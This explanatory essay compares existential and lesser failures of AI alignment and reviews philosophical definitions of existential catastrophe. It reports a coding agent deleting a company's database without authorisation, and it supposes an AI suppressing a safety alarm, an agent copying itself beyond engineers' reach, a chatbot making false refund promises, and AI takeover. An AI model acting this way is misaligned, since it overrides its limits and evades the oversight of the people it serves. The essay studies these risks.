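# Existential and Non-Existential Failures of AI Alignment, and How to Prioritise Between Them

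## Misaligned AI and the range of harm it could do

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend. A misaligned system pursues aims that differ from those its designers or users intended. The resulting harm could range from a lost afternoon's work to, on some accounts, human extinction. Researchers, companies and governments have to decide how much effort each part of that range deserves. Much of their disagreement concerns the distinction between existential catastrophes, roughly the events that would destroy most of the expected value of humanity's future, and all lesser failures, however terrible.

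### Basic terms

Suppose a shop wants its customer-service chatbot to solve customers' problems, and trains it on the satisfaction scores customers give after each chat. Promises of refunds earn high scores, so the training may produce a chatbot that promises refunds the shop will never pay. That chatbot is misaligned, although nobody tampered with it and its code has no bug. Misuse is different, because a fraudster who builds a chatbot to write fake invoices has an aligned system if it writes them as intended. Some authors use a stricter standard. Olle Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) describes AI whose goals are misaligned with core human values, and by that standard the fraudster's chatbot is misaligned too. The narrower meaning is easier to apply, since one can ask designers and users what they wanted.

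An alignment failure is an event in which misalignment causes harm or nearly does. For example, a customer might buy an expensive ticket because a chatbot wrongly promised a refund, and lose the money. It would still be a failure if a supervisor noticed the promise just in time to prevent the loss. A system can be misaligned for years without causing harm or coming close to it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself instead of only answering questions, might copy itself to rented servers abroad. The copies would then keep running after its engineers switched off the original. Definitions differ on whether the loss must be permanent, so if the engineers tracked down every copy within a week, the episode would count as a loss of control under some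 definitions but not others.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A single superintelligent system would outdo the leading physicists, programmers, negotiators and military planners at their own work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

People now discuss superintelligence as a near prospect because of results like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI is also speeding up its own development. *Independent Assessment of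 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put progress at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR had them design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

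The last term comes from decision theory. The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a medical example. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving incorrect advice in a consultation, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is

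0.01 × $500,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $5,000 per consultation.

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion also has an expected cost of $5,000. An insurer could budget for a frequent loss but be ruined by a rare one with the same expected cost. Kasirzadeh points out that people use the word "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability and its expected cost. Two people who disagree about whether a risk is "small" may therefore mean different things by the word.

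### Three cases

In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and deleted the data to "fix" it, without asking anyone. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental firms lost access to customer records and three months of reservations. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, demanded an explanation, the agent's reply listed the safety rules it had broken and described such a deletion as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible".

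*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the hosting company Railway, reports that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. It also confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, which makes this an alignment failure and not a badly worded order. The amount of harm depended a good deal on choices people had made beforehand. The agent had found an access key with the widest permissions Railway offers, and Railway's system carried out deletion requests of this kind at once, with no way for the customer to undo them. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay.

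In an invented case, an AI system runs a pesticide plant whose owners want high output within the safety limits, but training has produced a system that pursues high output and few alarms. One night it suppresses a pressure warning, a poisonous cloud drifts over the neighbouring town, and four thousand people die. Engineers cut the system off from the controls before dawn, and regulators remove the same model from every other plant. The disaster is on the scale of the one in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984.

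In a **permanent takeover**, a superintelligence with aims its makers did not intend gains control of the world's computing, industry and weapons, and people never regain it. They may or may not survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a lethal version in *Existential Risks* (2002), in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. Kasirzadeh retells a similar story, which a standard textbook attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

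There is now a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and finding it did not destroy the planet. This does not refute Minsky's story, where the danger comes from an aim with no limit on the means and enough power to act on it, not from the difficulty of the problem. Claude may have lacked such an aim, the power, or both, and the proof alone does not show which.

| Case | How many people does it harm? | How badly? | Can anyone undo it? |
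|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | One company and the rental firms that rely on it, with their customers | Disruption and lost business | Yes; the data came back within days |
| Chemical-plant disaster | Several thousand | Death or lasting injury | Not for the victims; the town and the country can recover |
| Permanent takeover | Everyone alive, and everyone who might live later | Anything from death to the loss of any say over the future | No |

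The chemical-plant disaster needs two answers in the last column, one for the people killed and one for society. No death is reversible, so if "irreversible" meant only that some victims never recover, a single fatal accident would be in the same category as the end of the world. But people outside the plant can still bury the dead, find the cause and change the rules, whereas nobody is in a position to do that after a permanent takeover.

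### Where the contrast came from

The scheme behind these questions comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which described the magnitude of a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly each member would fare) and its probability (the best available estimate of how likely the bad outcome is). Scope could be personal, local or global. Intensity could be "endurable", meaning that people could recover from the harm or find ways to live with it, or "terminal", meaning that the harm would annihilate its targets or permanently cripple them. Bostrom reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal.

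The other boxes also contain dreadful harms. A life sentence is personal and terminal, and genocide is local and terminal. A global recession is global and endurable. More surprisingly, so is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Bostrom added that such an empire would still be terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted, so the choice of box depends on whose fate one is describing. The deleted database is local and endurable on any reading. The chemical-plant disaster is terminal for the people it kills and endurable for the country around them. The takeover is global, and it is also terminal if it destroys or permanently cripples humanity's prospects.

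Bostrom had a practical reason for setting the global and terminal box apart. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from the error. He also made a claim about value that many readers have found harder to accept. He listed Chernobyl, Bhopal, both world wars and the Black Death, and judged that for humankind as a whole even the worst of these were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He insisted that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Still, the ripple remark shows what the grid leads to once one adds up value over the whole future of the species, and much of the later dispute about priorities is about whether to add up value this way.

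Bostrom ranked the sudden routes to extinction very roughly by likelihood and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might switch off.

As AI advanced, researchers and journalists applied the contrast to risks from AI in particular, and began to call the non-existential ones "social" or "ethical". Kasirzadeh traces this habit through survey papers, newspapers and social media. The usual criteria are again Bostrom's scope (how far the harm spreads) and intensity (whether people can recover from it). Häggström describes a matching division of labour, in which people in "AI safety" work mainly on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while people in "AI ethics" work mainly on present systems and on problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy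 and energy use.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has treated the risk of AI taking control as separate from its other harms. In May 2023, just after he left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, a CNN interviewer asked whether he regretted not having stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he replied that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. In a PBS interview, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he listed fake news, polarisation, unemployment and bias, then set them aside to discuss "a different risk", that of superintelligent AI taking control.

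Gebru was concerned about harm that had already begun. She had co-led Google's Ethical AI group and left the company in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounts that the paper warned that such models absorb racist and misogynist views from their training text and amplify them. Earlier work by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had found that facial-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. When the magazine asked Hinton to clarify, he stood by his ranking but said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

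The article replies that the effect of AI on real people, through worsened racism and sexism, is also an existential concern. The two sides are using "existential" in different senses. A wrongful arrest after a false face match can ruin someone's life, which in Bostrom's grid is a personal harm and possibly a terminal one, whereas Hinton meant a harm to everyone. The two statements therefore don't contradict each other. There is little evidence on whether attention to one concern takes attention from the other.

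The distinction between "social" and "existential" risks also doesn't show which harms come from misalignment. Several of the social risks that Kasirzadeh lists, such as cyberattacks and mass surveillance, are not alignment failures, because they involve AI that does exactly what its user wants. The deleted database is an alignment failure but has little to do with bias, privacy or deepfakes. It would be a mistake to treat every non-existential alignment failure as a topic in AI ethics, or to assume that the harms documented in AI ethics are all cases of misalignment.

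### Timing and magnitude

People often describe the same divide as one between "near-term" and "long-term" issues. That was a tolerable shorthand while superintelligence seemed far away. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published what Häggström calls the most ambitious forecast of its period, with a median date for transformative AI about three decades away. Häggström observed that by 2024 estimates were often in single-digit years, and proposed dropping the terms because it was confusing to call an event "long-term" when many experts expected it within the decade. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is not a forecast, and the speed-up may stall, but the possibility that superintelligence is so close strengthens the case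 for dropping the terms.

How soon a harm arrives is separate from how large it is. A permanent takeover in 2028 would be soon and existential. Hinton took roughly this view in 2023, calling AI an existential risk and adding, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reprinted, that "it's close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". A distant and limited harm could come from an AI system that manages irrigation in one valley in 2075. The farmers want healthy crops, but the system pursues low water use and ruins a season's harvest before anyone corrects it. The farmers lose a year's income but plant again the next year.

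People often confuse the two distinctions, partly because "long-term" can describe either when an event happens or how long its consequences last. An existential catastrophe has permanent consequences, even if it happens soon. Someone may worry about a takeover in 2028 for the sake of people who would have lived in the year 3000, or for the sake of children now at school, who would be equally under the AI's control.

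## What makes an outcome existential

A superintelligence permanently seizing control would be an existential catastrophe by almost any standard, and a coding agent deleting a database would not be. It is harder to classify cases where people keep a small chance of overthrowing the AI, or where civilisation collapses but has an even chance of recovering. Philosophers have proposed several definitions for such cases, and most of the later ones address a fault in an earlier one.

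### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. This is easy to understand, and *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) recommends the term "extinction risk" wherever it will do. But as a definition of the whole category, it includes some harmless events and excludes some terrible ones.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Extinction would be a catastrophe if it came early, but not if humanity had lasted as long as physics permits. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, even calls lasting that long a success, provided that humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by then.

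Defining existential risk in terms of our "species" is also a problem, because a species can go extinct without a disaster. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that over millions of years our descendants evolve into a new species, wiser and more altruistic than we are. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, even though every generation had raised the next.

Both faults disappear if the definition refers to the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. Greaves adds "sentient", because much of what would be lost is the capacity for a good life. "Earth-originating" includes people who have settled on other planets but excludes aliens, whose flourishing would not lessen the loss if life from Earth ended. Torres asks whether chimpanzees that outlived us would count as surviving intelligent life. They would not on Bostrom's account, because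 he uses "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. The definition also allows for artificial successors, but whether they could realise the future's value is a separate dispute.

Even the repaired definition is too narrow, because some existential catastrophes do not involve extinction. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a misaligned superintelligence that takes all power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

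Defining an existential catastrophe as extinction can also put it at the wrong date. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. If only extinction counts, however, the existential catastrophe is the eruption.

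### Loss of value

Greaves next keeps extinction as the standard of comparison and counts as existential any event that is about as bad, whether or not anyone survives it. The "value of the future of humanity" then means the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On one version of this definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value.

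This version depends on how things actually turn out, so nobody can apply it with confidence at the time. Suppose a dictator uses AI to take over the world and looks certain to rule forever. If the regime collapses after ten years, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, even though everyone who lived through it had every reason to call it one.

The definition also gives odd results for trivial acts. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. The small delay affects who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent tyranny. Helping caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this verdict is harmless, because nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help was just as likely to end in tyranny. Counting only predictable losses would rule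 the case out, but it would also bring the definition close to one based on expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this in 2015, defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The road-crossing no longer counts, because when it happened, it was no more likely to lead to a bad future than to a good one. The dictatorship counts even if it later collapses, because the takeover greatly reduced the expected value of the future at the time.

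Greaves turns the idea into a precise condition. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)].

Here V is the value of the future, and E(V) is its expected value on the evidence available now. E_C(V) is the expected value supposing that C happens, and E_X(V) is the expected value supposing that humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct. The left side is therefore the loss C would cause, and the expression in square brackets is the loss extinction would cause. The fraction α (alpha) sets how large the first loss must be relative to the second. Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

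For a worked example, let the future now be worth 100 and extinction 0, and suppose that failing to recover from a catastrophe would be as bad as extinction. A disaster that leaves a 95% chance of full recovery has an expected value of

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95,

which is a loss of 5. The same calculation for a collapse with a 40% chance of recovery and for an AI takeover with a 1% chance of escape gives these results:

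| Event | Chance of full recovery | Expected value afterwards | Loss | Existential at α = 50%? | Existential at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 95% | 95 | 5 | No | No |
| Collapse | 40% | 40 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Takeover | 1% | 1 | 99 | Yes | Yes |

The choice of zero point doesn't affect the comparison. If extinction were worth 1,000 and the present future 1,100, the disaster would still remove 5 of the 100 points that extinction would remove. More importantly, the example counts only the risk that humanity never recovers, so the calculated loss would still be 5 even if the disaster killed a billion people. Leaving out the deaths is a fair approximation only for someone who thinks the future is so large and valuable that a billion deaths are a tiny part of the total. Anyone who gives more weight to people alive today would have to add the deaths as a separate loss.

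### Bad news and bad events

Expected value depends on probabilities, which depend on what somebody knows. Greaves tests the definition on a case called "secret lock-in". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime has an AI technology that makes it impossible to dislodge, and only the dictator's inner circle knows this. Then the public finds out. Is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

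Suppose that, on the public's evidence, the resistance had a 90% chance of success, and that the future would be worth 100 if the resistance won and 0 if it lost. The expected value was 90 before the discovery and is about 0 after it. Simply comparing these figures would make the discovery an existential catastrophe, even though it did nothing to strengthen the regime. Like a positive test for a fatal disease, the discovery is terrible news but didn't cause the problem it revealed.

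Greaves's solution is to ask what the event would cause, holding fixed everything it would not affect. The technical name for this operation is counterfactual imaging. On the public's evidence there is a 10% chance that nobody can dislodge the regime, and in that case the discovery would reveal the truth. There is a 90% chance that the resistance can win. If convincing evidence of a lock-in turned up in that case, the evidence would be misleading, and the resistance could still win. The expected value therefore stays at 90, and the discovery costs nothing. (If false news of a lock-in made the resistance give up, that would be a real loss, and imaging would include it.)

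The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If engineers learn in March that a model copied itself beyond their reach in January, the harm dates from January. Greaves doubts that mistaking the discovery for the catastrophe would distort anyone's priorities, because plausibly nobody can make such bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. If the engineers stopped checking for escaped copies, for example, they would lose the chance of learning that there were none.

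Imaging can be used to identify which event is to blame, but whether that event is existential still depends on whose evidence one uses. Before the takeover, a member of the inner circle who knew about the technology would have expected a loss of all 100 points. A citizen who expected the resistance to win nine times out of ten would have expected a loss of 10. The takeover is therefore existential on the first person's evidence but not on the second's. They would agree about "a takeover that nobody can reverse", but people can rarely describe an event so completely in advance.

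In his 2002 paper, Bostrom accepted this dependence on evidence and gave a historical example. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. His later paper compares the situation to an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if one can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

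Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows. On that view the test carried no risk of igniting the atmosphere, however worried the physicists were. Greaves takes the option seriously. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and it is natural to think he was estimating a real feature of the situation, not just reporting how he felt. Objective probabilities also handle the secret lock-in well, because the chance of recovery drops sharply when the regime takes over and doesn't change when people find out.

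It is hard to say which chances count. If the laws of physics are deterministic, then at the level of particles the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event ever changes the expected value of anything. The chances must therefore come from some higher-level description of the world, such as politics or economics, and it isn't obvious which. For this reason Greaves leans towards using probabilities based on evidence instead, but admits that this raises a puzzle too. Suppose a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023 people's probabilities already take it into account, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value, and the tyranny seems not to be an existential catastrophe. The natural reply is to judge it by the evidence people had just before it began.

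For decisions about AI, it seems better to judge whether an outcome is existential by the available evidence than by objective chance. Nobody knows the objective chance that a given system will seize control, so a company that waited to learn it would have no basis for acting in the meantime. The drawback is that two experts with different information may classify the same scenario differently.

### Loss of potential

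Most writers on the subject define existential outcomes in terms of potential rather than actual or expected value. Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too soon or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

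Bostrom's paper also enlarges the grid he drew in 2002. To the original three levels of scope, which were personal, local and global, he adds "trans-generational" harms, which affect numerous generations, and "pan-generational" harms, which affect all or almost all future generations. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, and a "crushing" harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. Bostrom notes that one could extend the grid to include "cosmic" harms, which would also stop intelligent life from arising elsewhere in the part of the universe we could affect, and "hellish" harms, which would be much worse than death.

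In a second essay, *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), Torres objects to this way of defining the category. The essay discusses a 2008 version of the grid, but the objection also applies to the later one. The personal, local and global levels describe how many people an event affects at any one time, whereas the remaining levels describe how long the effects last. A single scale can't measure both. For example, a harmful but survivable mutation that parents pass on to their children has no proper place on the grid, because it might be personal in scope, affecting one family, but last for as long as humanity exists. Ageing causes the opposite problem, because it kills people everywhere but doesn't end the human line.

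Torres would use two scales, one for space and one for time, and require an existential risk to be at the top of both. This clearly improves the rest of the grid, but it makes less difference to the existential corner, because Bostrom plainly has in mind harms that affect humanity as a whole in every generation. The mutation does show that one can't identify an existential catastrophe by counting the generations it affects, since a slight inherited allergy could persist for many generations and still matter very little.

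Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, all of which refer to "technological maturity". He uses this term for the ability to produce goods and control nature at close to the highest level that could ever be feasible.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A misaligned AI kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks all further technological change |
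| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Machines without consciousness replace people and run a rich civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later loses them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials destroy a flourishing civilisation |

Stagnation can be a collapse that is never reversed, a plateau, or an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Bostrom finds the cycle implausible, because something would have to destroy every civilisation at about the same stage without ever killing everyone, and each generation of rebuilders would have to fail to learn from the last. In flawed realisation, humanity has mature technology but either never puts it to good use or uses it to produce something excellent that is bound to degenerate, for instance because humanity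 has split into factions that compete destructively.

A permanent takeover by a misaligned AI would usually count as extinction or flawed realisation, depending on whether Earth-originating intelligent life survived. Bostrom thinks people can ignore subsequent ruination in practice, because the only way to influence it today is to help humanity reach technological maturity in good condition.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Some of these catastrophes would not look like disasters. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis highlights Ord's claim that freezing the world in its present state would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could do far better. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child,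 who doesn't suffer at the time but may live with the consequences for life.

This depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves examines three possibilities. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests it on a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a global tyranny that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future, in which the tyranny falls and everything goes well afterwards, is still possible, so humanity's potential hasn't changed and the takeover doesn't count as existential. Taken literally, this reading would not count even extinction as existential, because there is always some tiny chance that a random fluctuation of matter will bring everyone back.

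Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can, a definition Ord considers in a note. But many of the scenarios people worry about are dangerous because people would not act well. If we assume that everyone in the dictatorship does the right thing, including the dictator, then the dictator resigns, and the dictatorship does not count as a catastrophe.

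The remaining reading of "potential" takes account of how likely the good futures are, which makes potential the same as expected value. Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential and on expected value are equivalent once "potential" is given its best meaning, and prefers to speak of expected value directly. Ord deliberately leaves the exact meaning open, but in passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he likewise says that a catastrophe can be existential even where "there remains some remote chance of recovery".

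Expected values also make it easier to describe what happens next in the dictatorship. If people do escape, the expected value of the future rises from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. If the last chance of escape disappears instead, they count a second existential catastrophe, since most of the remaining expected value has gone. The first catastrophe removed 99 points of expected value and the second removed 1. Both are existential despite this difference in size, because the condition compares each loss with the expected value that remained at the time.

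This definition can miss catastrophes that happen gradually. Suppose governments hand over control to AI systems in two stages, each of which removes 40% of the remaining expected value. The first stage reduces it from 100 to 60, and the second from 60 to 36. Neither stage is existential at α = 50%, but together they remove 64% of the original value. Someone who checked each decision separately would approve both and end up with an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis argues that the term should cover gradual losses as well as sudden ones, and cites Paul Christiano's account of an AI failure that may have no definite point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. To apply the definition sensibly to a gradual process, one has to treat the whole process as a single event.

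### Must the loss be permanent?

A definition of existential catastrophe based on expected value alone doesn't require the loss to last. Greaves illustrates this with "short-lived astronomical suffering", in which a powerful sadist creates a vast number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They outnumber all the people expected to live from 2200 onwards. Then the sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life after 2200 goes on as it would have anyway.

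If the torture is bad enough to cancel out all the good in the rest of history, the expected value of the future falls from 100 to 0, as it would in an extinction. This is an existential catastrophe by the condition above. Greaves nevertheless prefers, for practical reasons, a definition that requires a permanent loss and so excludes this case. The case is unrealistic, and the catastrophes people worry about all make things worse across the whole future, so a narrower definition keeps attention on them.

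That seems a reasonable choice of words, but it doesn't make the sadist's crime any less terrible. If such a crime were a real possibility, preventing it would be as urgent as preventing extinction. It may become less far-fetched if software can be conscious, because a computer could copy a suffering mind far faster than any sadist could raise human beings. Anyone who uses the narrower definition to set priorities would need to account separately for enormous but brief harms.

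The sadist's harm is permanent in one sense, because nothing done later can undo it, and a total that starts in the 2020s will always include it. Greaves therefore assesses the future from each later date onwards. From 2200 on, nothing is missing, so the loss is not permanent in the relevant sense.

Applying Greaves's test to expected values also deals with an objection that Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise against Bostrom's definition. They ask whether a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping counts as an existential catastrophe. It seems that it should, but if people do escape, the loss turns out not to have been permanent. On the day of the takeover, however, the future from 2200 onwards has lost 99% of its expected value, and so has the future from 3000 onwards. The expected loss extends over the whole future, whether or not people later escape.

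Torres argues instead that "permanent" is too strict, because it excludes a catastrophe that cripples civilisation for a billion years if humanity eventually recovers. Under an expected-value definition, whether such a catastrophe counts as existential depends on how much of the future's value comes after the recovery. Bostrom thinks most of it lies so far ahead that even a delay of several million years is "brief". On his assumptions, a million years of tyranny followed by a full recovery would not be an existential catastrophe. Many people will find that hard to accept, but they disagree with Bostrom more about how much weight to give the very distant future than about the word "permanent".

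Some recent work on AI uses a stricter standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recognises three existential outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. It argues that a collapse isn't irreversible just because recovery is unlikely, and that even a long failure to recover doesn't prove that it is. To call a loss permanent, it requires evidence of why people could never restore what they had. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly reserves the term "strict" loss of control of AI systems for cases in which no future action would enable society to recover.

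By these standards, the dictatorship with a 1% escape hatch is not yet an existential catastrophe, though it will very probably become one. The difference hardly matters to someone trying to prevent the takeover, which Greaves would call a certain loss of 99 points and Sienicki and Sienicki would call a 99% chance of losing 100. The stricter wording is useful after a takeover, as a reminder that people haven't yet lost everything. It also guards against a common shortcut in arguments about AI, which is to show that a system could do enormous damage and then assume that nobody could ever repair it.

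### Whose values, and how large a loss

The condition depends on value but doesn't specify what is valuable, so people with different values can reach different answers from the same facts. In Bostrom's plateau, for example, humanity survives at about today's level of technology and never gets much further. Someone who hopes for billions of years of happy life among the stars might give this outcome a value of 1 out of 100 and regard it as an existential catastrophe. It might get 80 from someone who thinks a peaceful and prosperous Earth is already close to the best we could hope for, and who therefore wouldn't consider it existential.

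Disagreement about how bad extinction is poses a more serious problem, because the formula measures other losses against it. Greaves mentions several reasons why someone might not think extinction enormously bad. Some moral views give little or no weight to people who will never exist, and others care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. Some people also believe that humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better without us. For them, the formula doesn't work. Suppose the future is worth −20 and extinction is worth 0. The bracket on the right side is then −20, and with α = 50% the threshold is −10. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −10, so every harmless event counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that such people need a different benchmark and leaves open what it should be.

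*Democratising Risk* makes a political objection to all definitions of this kind. If existential risk means a loss of value, the field that studies it is tied to the values of one group that is not representative of most people. The chapter recommends studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from whether they would be good or bad. Torres had raised a related worry about "potential". People can disagree about what would fulfil humanity's potential in ways that no fact about the world will settle. A transhumanist, who wants technology to take us beyond our present nature, may think we would fulfil it by becoming something greater, and an anarcho-primitivist by returning to hunting and gathering.

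Bostrom says that his first two classes of existential risk, extinction and stagnation, are purely descriptive, but concedes that the other two require a judgement about what a good future would be. He also counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some moral theory regards it as fairly benign, and denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition.

A purely descriptive list of existential outcomes would let people with different values discuss the same events, which is useful in science and international negotiations, but it would not remove their disagreement. Sienicki and Sienicki come close to such a list with their three outcomes, yet they accept that permanent disempowerment involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. People also choose what goes on the list because they think those outcomes are especially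 bad. Greaves observes that people who differ in their values will disagree either about which events are existential or about how bad the existential ones are. It isn't clear that either argument is easier to have.

Even people who share all their values and evidence have to choose a threshold for how large a loss counts as existential. Greaves deliberately leaves this threshold, α, vague because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is also vague. Ord also declines to set a figure, but his description, "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", suggests something closer to 90% than to 50%. Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" into the definition. The looser phrase "most of the expected value" corresponds to an α of 50%. Convergence Analysis also proposes calling lasting losses below the threshold "non-existential trajectory changes", and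 adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

The choice of α affects whether the collapse, a loss of 60 points, counts as existential, but it doesn't change the category of the disaster, a loss of 5, or the takeover, a loss of 99. The estimate of recovery matters just as much for the collapse. If new evidence raised the chance of recovery from 40% to 55%, the loss would fall to 45 points, and the collapse would no longer be existential even at α = 50%. It would then be in the same category as the disaster, despite being nine times as bad.

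## Whether an AI takeover must be an existential catastrophe

A takeover that leaves humanity a 1% chance of escape destroys 99% of the future's expected value only if a future under AI control is worth nothing. Many people take that for granted, but it is one of several assumptions in the usual reasoning:

1. AI systems take control of the world from humanity.
2. Humanity never regains control.
3. The AIs do little of value with the future.
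4. The future would have been worth much more if humanity had kept control.
5. Therefore the takeover destroys most of the future's expected value, which makes it an existential catastrophe.

This list does not include human extinction. The superintelligence in *Beyond Existential Risk* that conserves people the way we conserve giant pandas causes an existential catastrophe even though our species survives. Conversely, AIs might kill everyone but be sentient (able to feel) and live rich, happy lives for billions of years. Greaves argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the newcomers had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. A footnote adds that even an AI that felt nothing could drive humanity extinct without causing an existential catastrophe, if it went on to create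 large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Human extinction is also different from the end of the civilisation humans started. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that AIs that killed every human would still carry on that civilisation. Someone whose only aim was to keep it going would therefore have no reason to work on AI alignment. Few people have only that aim, because most also care what a civilisation is like and who is in it.

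### Losing control for good

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where AIs gain power through deals with people and largely honour those deals, as well as futures in which digital copies of human minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

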